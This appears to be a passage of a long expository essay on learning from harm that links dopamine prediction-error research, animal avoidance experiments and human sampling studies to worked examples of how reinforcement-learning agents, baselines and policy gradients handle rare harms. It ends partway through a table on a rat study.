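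Suppose a learner applied the same division to a harm of size H and probability p. The error when the harm occurs is −H(1 − p), and the standard deviation is H√(p(1 − p)), so the scaled error is −√((1 − p)/p), which does not depend on H. This is about −31.6 for a harm with probability 1/1000 and −1 for a harm with probability 1/2. The learner would respond strongly to any rare harm, but it would respond no more strongly to a catastrophe than to an equally likely minor injury.

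That calculation goes well beyond the experiment, which tested rewards, not harms. The worst outcome was a smaller drink, and a "rare" outcome occurred about once every seven or eight trials. The study also didn't show that the stronger dopamine responses speed up learning. In a separate choice task, the same monkeys learned faster from Normal distributions, and during learning their pupils responded more to rare prediction errors than to common ones of the same size. But the neural recordings came from a task in which the monkeys only looked at familiar pictures and drank.

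### From missing juice to actual harm

Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. Rothenhoefer and colleagues used a resting rate below 8 impulses per second as one of the signs that a cell was a dopamine neuron. At 5 impulses per second, a 200-millisecond pause removes about one impulse, while a burst can add several. Schultz notes that negative errors therefore have a narrower range, and that a fair measurement must include the full duration of the pause. If two outcomes both stop the cell, the response can be the same even when one is much worse, unless the worse one causes a longer pause. This resembles the cap on errors in DQN, which made the size of a large harm irrelevant to the agent's corrections.

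The asymmetry has also misled researchers. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, considered experiments in which reward followed a cue only some of the time, so that errors persisted after learning. Because firing represents negative errors only weakly, positive and negative errors don't cancel when averaged over many trials, and the average rises gradually toward the time of reward. Other researchers had interpreted this rise as a signal of uncertainty.

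Few dopamine neurons fire in response to harm. Schultz reviews four studies of awake animals in which air puffs, salty liquid or electric shocks excited between 11% and 29% of the neurons. Most of the others fired less or did not react. Prediction changed the responses to air puffs, but the neurons did not burst and pause around an expected value as they do for rewards.

Some of the excitation may have little to do with harm. When warnings of an air puff alternated with reward cues, 65% of dopamine neurons responded to the warnings if both cues used the same sense, such as two pictures, compared with 11% if they used different senses. The neurons may have been responding partly to the warnings' resemblance to the reward cues. Kobayashi and Schultz (2014), in *Reward Contexts Extend Dopamine Signals to Unrewarded Stimuli*, found that strong responses to unrewarded stimuli faded, and often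 vanished, as the setting became less associated with reward. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, concluded that responses to unpleasant events also depend on how rewarding the setting is.

Fear learning depends heavily on other parts of the brain, and neurons there also respond less to a shock that the animal expects. This happens in the amygdala, which is central to learned fear, and in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in pain and defense. The principle behind the Rescorla–Wagner rule therefore seems to hold for shocks as well as juice rewards, though through different circuits.

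Dopamine's response to a warning signal depends on what the animal is about to do as well as on the harm the signal predicts. Dopamine release can rise at the signal when the animal is about to avoid the harm, but it tends to fall when the animal cannot escape.

### Is it a reward prediction error at all?

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the field is probably about to revise the theory substantially or abandon it. Dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and activity. The textbook pattern is clearest in cells that connect the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, though some findings don't fit even there.

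In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release climbed steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected. If dopamine signals prediction error, it shouldn't climb when the prediction is correct. But a temporal-difference model produces the same climb if the animal's estimate of value rises faster and faster as the goal gets nearer. Other researchers think the climb reflects motivation, and the question is still debated.

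Another proposal is that dopamine signals salience, or how strongly an event stands out, whether it is good or bad. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, defended the standard theory against some of the evidence for this proposal. He divided the dopamine response into a brief first burst to almost any noticeable stimulus and a later main part that reflects the value of the reward. Researchers who average over both parts could mistake the first for the whole signal.

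In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed a larger departure, the causal-inference account, in which an animal works backward from a reward to the events that tended to precede it, instead of predicting forward from each cue. Researchers test the two accounts by giving extra rewards without the cue. The cue is still followed by reward as often as before, but it is less informative about when rewards come. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, rats learned to associate two cues with two different foods, and the experimenters then also gave one of the foods without either cue. The rats approached less in response to that food's cue, and a model of causal learning matched their dopamine signals better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

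Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the forward-looking view with a similar experiment on mice. Extra uncued rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but extra rewards with their own cue did not. The causal model could not easily explain this difference. A temporal-difference model could explain it if the time between trials had its own value. Uncued rewards raise that value, so the original cue brings a smaller increase in value.

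A theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose how it divides time into situations, because it can then fit many results. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training neural networks with temporal-difference errors. The networks developed representations similar to those in the researchers' best hand-designed model.

A third group of critics accepts that dopamine signals a prediction error but denies that the error concerns only value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reported three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. The rats learned what came next, even when it was another neutral cue, but the earlier cues did not become valuable in themselves. Seitz (2022) presented cues after rewards instead of before them and found that rats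 associated each cue with the particular reward that had preceded it. Briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons disrupted this learning, which a theory about predicting future value does not obviously explain.

If the third group is right, the rats in Steinberg and colleagues' stimulation experiment may have learned that sucrose follows the visual cue, not that the cue is good. Learning would still depend on surprise, but correctly predicting how good or bad an outcome will be would no longer be enough to stop it. A change in flavor could restart it even if the value stayed the same. Several groups have extended the standard model in this direction by giving different dopamine neurons separate predictions about different features of the world. Dudhabhate and Costa accept that such extensions explain much of the evidence, but doubt that any theory confined to value can explain learning that involves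 no reward.

### Animals and programs

This dispute, like the one over blocking, doesn't arise for an artificial agent, because its programmer can print its prediction error at every step. Even if the reward-prediction theory were entirely correct, we still wouldn't know whether the agent's policy stops changing when its predictions do. The agent also lacks the special response to rare rewards, unless its designer adds some form of scaling.

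The brain is more useful as a source of designs for agents than as evidence of how they will behave. Animals appear to have separate circuits for learning from harm, responses that adjust to the spread of outcomes, and many predictions side by side instead of one average. A programmer could build any of these into an agent and measure whether it then handles rare harms better. The experiments that switched neurons on and off also have an exact equivalent in software. A researcher can set the agent's error to zero at each harm, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the training to see how often the agent still takes the risky action. For a large network, we can't predict that result from the update rule alone or from recordings in monkeys.

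## How a predicted harm still changes what an agent does

Kamin's rats could not control the shock, so their fear reveals little about what happens to an action once an animal predicts its consequences. Psychologists studied that question with avoidance experiments, in which the animal's behavior determines whether the harm occurs. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, distinguishes two kinds of avoidance. In active avoidance, the animal must act to prevent the harm, as when a gate opens and a rat has five seconds to run down an alley before a shock begins. In passive avoidance, the animal must refrain from acting, as when a rat that has learned to run down the alley for food is now shocked there instead, and soon stays in the start box. An artificial agent that gives up a risky action resembles the rat in passive avoidance, but active avoidance posed the hardest puzzle for theories of learning.

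### The avoidance puzzle

In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne reported training dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later a severe shock came through the floor unless the dog had jumped to the other side. After a few shocks, most dogs jumped in time on nearly every trial. In a follow-up with Leon Kamin, they switched the shock off. The dogs went on jumping for 200 trials, and tended to jump sooner after the signal than they had before.

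The Rescorla–Wagner rule seems to imply that the dogs should have stopped jumping. The signal kept coming without a shock, so its associative strength should have fallen to zero. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006) explain a similar difficulty for theories of reward in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* In those theories, an action persists because something good follows it, but nothing seems to follow a successful jump.

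The psychologist Orval Mowrer had proposed an answer in 1947, known as two-factor theory. The first factor is classical conditioning, through which the animal comes to fear the signal because it precedes the shock. The second is reward. Jumping turns the signal off or takes the animal away from it, and the resulting drop in fear strengthens the jump. Mowrer thought the animal learned to escape the frightening signal and avoided the shock only as a by-product.

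*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence against this theory. If fear drives the jump, an animal that has lost its fear should stop jumping. But the dogs kept jumping after many presentations of the signal without shock, which normally removes fear. The theory also implied that patients who leave a feared situation while still frightened will learn to flee, because leaving brings relief. But patients in exposure therapy improved about equally whether they ended a session with high or low fear.

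Rats also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals with no warning signal, although the theory requires a signal for the animal to fear. Its defenders replied that the passage of time can serve as the signal. Critics also objected that animals often avoid well while showing little fear. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, defenders answered that "fear" should mean an internal expectancy rather than visible fright. That brings the theory closer to one about predictions, but it does not explain why animals keep avoiding the harm after they stop expecting it. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017) reports that such criticisms helped push avoidance out of favor as a model of fear and anxiety by the mid-1980s.

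### An actor and a critic

The actor–critic design from reinforcement learning keeps Mowrer's two factors but changes how they interact. The critic predicts the value of each situation, and the actor stores a preference for each action. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) explains that the same temporal-difference error can correct both. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the critic raises its prediction and the actor becomes more likely to repeat that action.

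Suppose the dog's critic has learned that the signal leads to a harm of 100, so V = −100. The dog now jumps for the first time and lands in safety, which has a value of 0. With no discounting, the error is

δ = 0 + 0 − (−100) = +100

The dog's situation is much better than predicted, even though nothing good has happened to it. The stronger the prediction of harm, the larger this prediction error.

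The table shows a run of jumps. After each jump, the critic adjusts its prediction by a fifth of the error, and the actor adds a hundredth of the error to its preference for jumping. The preference for staying remains at 0. The difference between the two preferences is the log-odds of jumping, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of jumping to the probability of staying.

| Jump | V before the jump | Error | Preference for jumping afterward | Probability of jumping next time |
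|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −80 | +80 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −64 | +64 | 2.44 | 0.92 |
| 5 | −41 | +41 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 10 | −13 | +13 | 4.46 | 0.989 |
| 20 | −1.4 | +1.4 | 4.94 | 0.993 |

By the twentieth jump the signal predicts almost no harm, because safety has followed it every time in the dog's recent experience. In Mowrer's terms, the fear and the relief have both gone. But the preference for jumping is a stored number, and the actor changes it only when there is an error. As the errors shrink to zero, the preference approaches 5 and stays there. Switching off the shock makes no difference to a dog that always jumps, because it would not have felt the shock.

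The actor–critic model therefore predicts both findings that were problems for two-factor theory, that the action persists and that it does so without fear. The model also reverses part of the argument from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because escaping a predicted harm produces a large positive error even though the harm itself may produce no error when it occurs.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar et al., 2018) describes a rodent experiment that isolates the effect of a predicted harm. At first, a light came on and an inescapable shock followed about ten seconds later. The experimenters then let the animals jump to safety and, at the same time, turned off the shock permanently. Over the next 20 trials, the animals learned to jump sooner and sooner. No jump ever prevented a shock, so the animals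 must have learned from the harm they predicted.

Kim and colleagues tested whether avoiding a loss works like a reward. They scanned the brains of 16 people choosing between two actions. On some trials, the better action won a dollar 60% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time. On others, the better action avoided the loss of a dollar 60% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to rewards, rose after a win or an avoided loss and fell after a loss or a missed win. This is consistent with the model, in which safety can act as a reward when the alternative is harm.

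The same scans provide less evidence for the model's prediction error. On trials with a possible loss, Kim and colleagues looked for activity that rose when an expected loss did not occur and fell when an unexpected loss did, but found none at their statistical threshold. They found the opposite signal, which rose with unexpected losses, in the insula and several other areas. Perhaps separate circuits handle the two kinds of error, as the recordings of dopamine and fear circuits also suggest. The study had 16 participants, so it may also have missed a weak signal.

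### When avoidance fades

Avoidance does not always last. In the rodent experiment, the animals kept jumping for many trials, but after 270 they were staying in the first compartment past the moment when the shock used to come. Moutoussis and colleagues explain the decline by dividing the ten seconds into separate moments, each with its own value. An animal that always jumps at the first moment learns nothing about the later ones, so those keep their negative values. But occasionally an animal jumps a little late, finds that the later moment is harmless, and becomes slightly more willing to wait. It jumps later and later until it stops jumping.

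In a computer simulation, the same researchers turned off the shock and blocked the jump for a while, as therapists do when they ask patients to enter a feared situation without their usual precautions. The agent had to pass through every moment, and its predictions improved. They did not have to recover completely, because once they were good enough for the agent to wait now and then, its own experience finished correcting them.

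Avoidance also fades if it is penalized. Suppose each jump in the earlier example carries a penalty of 1 and the shock is off. After a run of jumps, V settles near −1, the penalty for jumping. When the dog stays put, it receives no penalty, and the error of +1 strengthens staying. But the dog stays put on fewer than 1% of trials at first, so with the step sizes in the table it needs roughly 7,500 trials before it jumps only half the time.

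Whether the learned response lasts also depends on the actor's learning rule. In *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) simulated rats that pressed a lever to prevent shocks. Their actor changes the weight m of the chosen action by ε(δ − m), where most actor–critic models use εδ. The extra −m pulls the weight toward the latest error, so the weight shrinks when errors are zero. With their ε of 0.005, it would halve after about 138 uses of the action. In such an agent, accurate prediction erodes the learned response. If the harm is still present, the agent eventually fails to respond, is harmed, and relearns the response.

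Animals differ widely in how long they keep avoiding a harm that has stopped. Behaviorist Book Club reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which three rats that had learned to postpone shocks by pressing a bar stopped pressing within one four-hour session after the shocks ended. They kept pressing longer when a warning noise had preceded each shock. Myers and colleagues note that Wistar Kyoto rats, a strain used to study vulnerability to anxiety, learn to avoid faster than ordinary laboratory rats and take longer to stop.

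People can keep avoiding a predicted harm even when this means giving up a larger reward. Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig (2022), in *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, showed 40 volunteers an orange triangle 12 times, with an unpleasant electric shock on 75% of those times. The volunteers then made 324 choices between a hypothetical 25 cents and a larger sum, up to 250 cents, that carried a stated chance of seeing the triangle again. They received no more shocks, but many kept giving up the larger sum to avoid the triangle, and the influence of fear on the volunteers' choices declined only modestly.

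The volunteers' caution may have been more reasonable than it looks. In training, the triangle stayed on screen for seven seconds and the shock came near the end. During the choices, the triangle appeared for only 1.2 seconds, and nobody told the volunteers that the shocks were over. Seeing it briefly without a shock was therefore weak evidence that it had become safe.

### Predicting a harm and choosing the wrong response

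An animal can predict a harm accurately and still fail to avoid it. In standard avoidance experiments, about a quarter of rats freeze at the warning signal instead of moving to safety. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, lengthened the warning, and every rat then learned to avoid the shock perfectly. The poor avoiders had evidently predicted the shock, but the prediction triggered freezing, an inborn reaction suited to immediate danger, which interfered with moving to safety.

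In people, such a direct link from prediction to action can help. Krypotos and colleagues taught volunteers that a shock followed one shape and not another, and then removed the electrodes. The volunteers were still quicker to move away from the first shape than toward it, although moving away had never brought them any benefit.

Solomon describes experiments in which researchers punish an avoidance response with the same shock that created it. An animal that has learned to run from a shock often runs more at first when running brings that shock. Punishing it with a loud horn instead stops the running sooner. The punishment is equally severe in both experiments, but the shock also revives the animal's original reason to run.

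According to Solomon's review, punishment works far better when the animal has a rewarded alternative. In a 1943 experiment he cites, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded animals for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once a second route opened, the animals never took the first one again. Without an alternative, a hungry animal must "take a chance or go hungry," and it often returns to the punished action. An error can make one action less likely only by making another more likely, and this is also central to the mathematics of artificial agents.

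### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Many artificial agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly so that actions with better outcomes become more likely. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let θ be one of the adjustable numbers that determine it. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent changes θ by

α(r − b) · ∂log π(a)/∂θ

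The derivative measures how much a small increase in θ raises the log-probability of the chosen action. The number b is the baseline, a predicted reward that the agent subtracts from the actual one. Either the critic's V or the average reward of several attempts at the same task can serve as the baseline.

Here the worry about prediction takes a precise form. If the baseline already includes the harm, does subtracting it remove the pressure to avoid the harm? On average it removes none. Let R(a) be the average reward of action a. Leaving out the step size, the average update is the sum over all actions of

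π(a) · (R(a) − b) · ∂log π(a)/∂θ

Since the derivative of log π(a) is the derivative of π(a) divided by π(a), the sum equals

Σ R(a) · ∂π(a)/∂θ − b · Σ ∂π(a)/∂θ

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so when θ changes, the total increase in some equals the total decrease in the others. The last sum is therefore zero, and b disappears.

The simplest case has two actions. The agent takes a risky action with probability q and then certainly suffers a harm of H. Otherwise it takes a safe action worth 0. Let θ be the log-odds of the risky action. The derivative is then 1 − q for the risky action and −q for the safe one, so the average update is

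q(−H − b)(1 − q) + (1 − q)(0 − b)(−q) = −q(1 − q)H

With q = 0.5 and H = 100, this is −25 for any baseline, but the baseline changes how much of the learning comes from each action.

| Baseline | Error after the risky action | Update from the risky action | Error after the safe action | Update from the safe action | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −50 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| −50 | −50 | −25 | +50 | −25 | −25 |
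| −100 | 0 | 0 | +100 | −50 | −25 |

An agent with no baseline learns only from suffering the harm. In the second row, the harm is fully predicted in the sense that the baseline equals the true average reward, and each action lowers the log-odds by exactly 25. In the last row, the agent expects the harm every time, so it learns nothing from the harm, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies. But it still learns as fast as before, from the safe action, whose reward is 100 higher than expected.

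In the proof, the baseline can depend on the situation and on everything that happened earlier, but not on the action the agent has just chosen. Suppose a designer subtracted a separate prediction for each action, −100 for the risky one and 0 for the safe one. Both errors would then be zero, and q would not change. The argument in the first section relies on this kind of prediction, which takes the risky action as given. A designer could build such an agent by mistake, but the ordinary critic predicts the value of a situation before the agent chooses, averaging over everything the agent might do. At q = 0.3, that value is −30. The risky action then produces an error of −70 and the safe one an error of +30, so both lower q.

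The result also holds for rare harms, with pH in place of H. If the risky action causes the harm one time in a thousand, the average update at q = 0.5 is −0.025. Nearly all of that average comes from updates of about −50 when the harm occurs. Between harms, the agent receives almost no information that distinguishes the two actions.

### A policy that hardly varies

The average update contains the factor q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. Near 0 this matters little, because the agent rarely takes the risky action. Near 1, the agent takes the risky action almost every time, expects the result, and hardly learns. The table uses H = 100 and, except in the third column, a baseline equal to the true average reward, −qH.

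| q | Average update | Update after a harm, with no baseline | Update after a harm, with the baseline | Update after a safe choice, with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25 | −50 | −25 | −25 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −10 | −1 | −81 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −1 | −0.01 | −98 |
| 0.999 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.0001 | −99.8 |

With a step size of 0.001, an agent that starts at q = 0.99 needs about 1,080 trials to bring q down to 0.5, and suffers about 1,030 harms on the way. From q = 0.999, it needs about 10,100 trials. If q is exactly 1, the agent never learns.

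Without the baseline, the agent would still learn at the same average rate. It learns slowly because its behavior hardly varies, and it has to try other actions to discover that the risky one is worse. Lloyd and Dayan describe the general problem as a balance between exploration, trying actions to learn what they lead to, and exploitation, choosing what already seems best. An agent that stops exploring while its habits are harmful can predict the harm perfectly and still go on causing it. If it stops after it has become safe, the problem is different, because it no longer gathers experience of the danger.

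The table does give a reason for concern about prediction itself. At q = 0.99, an agent with no baseline learns a little from every harm, whereas an agent with an accurate baseline learns almost nothing from the harms and nearly everything from the one choice in a hundred that is safe. The two agents learn the same amount on average over many runs. But a run of 50 trials has a 60% chance of including no safe choice, and in such a run the agent without a baseline makes 100 times as much progress as the agent with one.

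With a different baseline, b = −(1 − q)H, the update is exactly the average, −q(1 − q)H, whichever action the agent takes. At q = 0.99 this baseline is −1, while the true average reward is −99. So the most accurate prediction is not always the baseline that gives the steadiest learning, although the two are equal at q = 0.5.

### Baselines that change the path of learning

Wesley Chung, Valentin Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond Variance Reduction* (2021) that even in simple choice tasks, the baseline can determine whether an agent settles on the best action or a worse one. Engineers have usually treated the baseline only as a way to reduce random variation between updates, because it doesn't change the average update.

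In the two-action case, suppose the baseline is −150, perhaps because the harm used to be larger. The risky action still gives a reward of −100, which is 50 better than predicted, so each harm makes the agent *more* likely to repeat the action. A safe choice would shift the agent toward safety by even more, so the average update still favors safety. But the agent has to make that choice before the risky action becomes too likely.

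With the ordinary policy gradient, learning eventually slows because the updates shrink as q approaches 1. The natural policy gradient, a common variant, removes this slowdown. With two actions, it divides each update by q(1 − q), so the average update is −H for any q. This seems to solve the problem of a policy that hardly varies. With a step size of 0.01, the log-odds of the risky action should fall by 1 per trial on average.

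Yet if the baseline stays at −150, each risky choice raises the log-odds by 0.5/q. If an agent starts at q = 0.5 and takes the risky action first, q rises to 0.73. Two more risky choices raise it to 0.84 and then 0.91. The chance of a safe choice falls so quickly that, in about 24% of runs, the agent never makes one. In those runs it causes the harm on every trial, even though its average update at every step strongly favors the safe action.

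An accurate baseline removes this trap, since the harm can never turn out better than predicted. A baseline that starts at −150 but learns also weakens the trap. If the critic corrects a fifth of its error each time, the baseline rises toward −100, the spurious reinforcement fades, and q levels off at about 0.97. The agent still makes a safe choice about once in 30 trials, and one such choice is enough to reverse the habit.

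Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved a more general result in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022). When an agent trained with the natural policy gradient uses the true value of its situation as the baseline, the probability that it chooses the best action never vanishes, and it converges on the best policy. They attributed the benefit to less aggressive updates, not to lower variance, which remains unbounded with or without the baseline. In this setting, predicting the harm correctly keeps the agent trying the safe action long enough to learn that it is better.

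## Learning about a harm that is seldom or never met

The results on baselines concern agents that have experienced the outcomes of their actions. When a harm is rare, an agent may take the risky action hundreds of times without ever encountering the harm.

### Before the first harm

If an action causes a harm with probability p, the chance of taking it n times without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1000 this gives:

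| Risky choices so far | Learners that have met no harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If a learner that has never met the harm started at V = 0, its prediction error has been zero on every trial. The error is also zero for a rat that has fully learned that a shock follows a noise, so someone who saw only the errors couldn't tell the two learners apart. No step size would help the first learner, because any multiple of zero is zero.

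Averages over many learners hide the problem. After 500 risky choices, the average observed rate of harm matches the true rate of 1 in 1,000, but no single learner has observed that rate. About 61% have seen no harm, and the other 39% have seen it at least once in 500 choices, which is at least twice the true rate.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give a medical example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Parents could read on a government website that up to one child in 1,000 would develop a high fever after a common vaccination. At that rate, a doctor who has vaccinated 500 children has a 61% chance of never having seen such a fever. An agent that learns only from reward can likewise go through many trials without meeting a rare harm, and it has no written description of the risk to learn from.

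Choosing actions by their past results makes it even easier to underestimate a rare harm. Suppose an engineer tries ten equally dangerous actions 500 times each and keeps the one with the best results. That action will almost certainly be one that hasn't caused its harm yet. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves more generally that an option's average reward can overstate its true value when an analyst uses the data to decide which option to examine and when to stop.

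### The hot stove effect

Once the harm has happened, the bias can reverse. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this mistake. A learner that underestimates an option avoids it, so the error persists, whereas a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error.

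*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if the learner never avoids an option completely. Suppose payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. In expectation, the ten extra payoffs bring a first average of +1 down to about +0.17, while the single extra payoff brings a first average of −1 up only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

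Denrell proves that the bias also affects a learner that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a constant step size. Bayesian learners are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of them are still too pessimistic. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it lasts only if the learner stops sampling or nearly stops.

Suppose a risky action always brings a reward of 1 but also causes a harm of 100 once in a thousand times, so its average reward is 0.9. A safe action always brings 0.5. The agent stores a separate value for each action and chooses the action with the higher value. After a long run without harm, the risky action's value is close to 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first harm lowers it to about −9.

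In the earlier example with H = 100, a similar drop soon faded, but only because the agent kept taking the action. This agent switches to the safe action, so nothing corrects the −9, and it gives up the better action permanently after one piece of bad luck. Learning has stopped, but the result is too much caution, the reverse of the original worry. The dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had ended also missed the experience that would have corrected them.

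The caution lasts only if the agent stops trying the risky action. If this agent explores by choosing at random on 10% of trials, it takes the risky action on 5% of trials while it prefers the safe one. After 29 harmless tries, or about 580 trials, it prefers the risky action again.

Here the agent is right to return to the risky action. Suppose instead that the harm is 10,000, so that the risky action's true average is −9. The first harm lowers its value to −999, but 73 harmless tries bring it back above 0.5. The agent has a 93% chance of getting through those tries without harm, and if it does, it prefers the risky action until the next harm. A harm a hundred times larger therefore keeps the agent away only two and a half times as long. In a neural network, avoidance is even less secure, because updates from other situations can also change the value of an action that the agent has given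 up.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the hot stove effect, but makes learners more likely to persist with poor options. With a step size of 0.001, the first harm, of size 100, lowers the risky action's value only from 1 to 0.9, so the agent keeps choosing it, which is correct if the harm is rare enough. But if the harm happens once in 100 choices, the risky action is worth 0 on average, and this agent takes roughly 700 choices and seven harms to abandon it, while the faster learner abandons it after one harm.

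A learner can also track how uncertain its estimates are. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) reports a smaller bias for an algorithm that uses confidence intervals, which allow for the possibility that an option's poor record is due to chance.

Experience can lead learners to prefer a risky action when its harm is rare, although the hot stove effect is usually described as making learners avoid risk. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average if the gamble's outcomes are symmetric, but may come to prefer the gamble if its outcomes are negatively skewed, as with frequent small gains and a rare large loss. In the example with a harm of 100, after enough time for 500 risky choices, about 61% of agents have met no harm and value the risky action at 1, which is too high. The other 39%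 have met the harm and, without exploration, have stopped taking the action.

### People who learn by sampling

Hertwig and colleagues tested how people respond to rare outcomes they have learned about from experience. They gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, then chose one button for a single draw that earned or lost them real money. Sampling a loss cost nothing, so these students had no need to avoid a button while learning about it.

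The table shows the six problems. Each student faced three of them, so each percentage comes from 25 people.

| Option with the rare payoff | Alternative | Rare payoff | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 3 for certain | 0, bad | 36% | 88% |
| −32 (10%) or 0 (90%) | −3 for certain | −32, bad | 36% | 72% |
| 4 (20%) or 0 (80%) | 3 (25%) or 0 (75%) | 4, good | 64% | 44% |
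| −4 (80%) or 0 (20%) | −3 for certain | 0, good | 72% | 44% |
| 32 (10%) or 0 (90%) | 3 for certain | 32, good | 48% | 20% |
| 32 (2.5%) or 0 (97.5%) | 3 (25%) or 0 (75%) | 32, good | 64% | 12% |

Sampling made an option more popular when its rare payoff was bad and less popular when that payoff was good. Students who sampled therefore chose as if they gave rare payoffs less weight than their probability warranted. All the differences except that in the third row were statistically significant. The second row is the closest to a rare harm. Its gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss of 3, yet 72% of the students who sampled chose it.

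Much of the effect came from small samples. The median student drew 15 payoffs per problem, about seven from each option, and in 78% of cases the rare payoff appeared less often than its probability implied. In the second-row problem, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often.

Recent payoffs also influenced the students' choices more than early ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves, the average payoffs in the second half predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%. Giving recent payoffs more weight can produce the same bias even in a large sample, because a rare payoff has usually not happened recently.

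### Is it only a shortage of samples?

Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006 that people underweight rare events because they see too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that this sampling error does not fully explain the bias. This matters in practice because more experience would fix a shortage of samples but not a tendency to neglect most of them.

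Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, report an experiment in which a shortage of encounters with the harm is unlikely to explain people's risk-taking. People chose 100 times between a certain 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. They took the gamble on 71% of trials, although a typical participant saw about ten large losses. After every choice they saw what both options had paid, so they still saw the gamble's outcomes when they avoided it, which rules out the hot stove effect. A general taste for risk doesn't explain the result either, because another group took a gamble with a rare gain of 10, and an average of +0.1, on only 28% of trials.

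A running average can produce the same overall rate. If its step size is 0.5, three gains in a row are usually enough to make the gamble look good again after a loss. A learner that follows this average would take the gamble on about 72% of trials. But a loss would affect that learner's next choice most and each later choice less, whereas the participants were least deterred three trials after a loss and then became warier again.

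People may instead base each choice on a few remembered trials. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022) examines the debate over whether people do this or adjust a weighted average after each payoff.

Horowitz and Plonsky also gave the task to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models took the losing gamble on 74 to 90% of trials, depending on the model and on how it received the history of payoffs. Between 81 and 98% of their choices matched the simple rule of picking whichever option had just paid more. They avoided the gamble right after a loss and mostly returned to it one trial later. Both models are far behind current ones. They read their past payoffs as text while their weights stayed fixed, so the result concerns how a model uses its recent history, not how reward training changes it.

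When people see only the payoff of the option they chose, the hot stove effect should make them less likely to neglect rare losses, but it is not always strong enough to make them cautious. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert studied options whose payoffs changed over time and found that the typical participant did not become risk averse.

None of these experiments used a probability near 1 in 1,000. The rarest payoff had a probability of 2.5%, and most "rare" ones had 10% or 20%. A person who drew seven times from an option with a 1-in-1,000 harm would have a 99.3% chance of never encountering it.

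### Rats and rare extreme losses

Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024) tested much rarer outcomes in *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*. In their 2026 revision, they report that 20 rats chose among four holes in 41 sessions of 20 minutes, making about 120 choices per session. A choice brought either sugar pellets or a time-out, during which the rat could not earn anything. Each hole combined one of two pellet schedules with one of two time-out schedules.

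| Schedule | 50% of outcomes | 40% | 10% | Rare and extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-outs, limited | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
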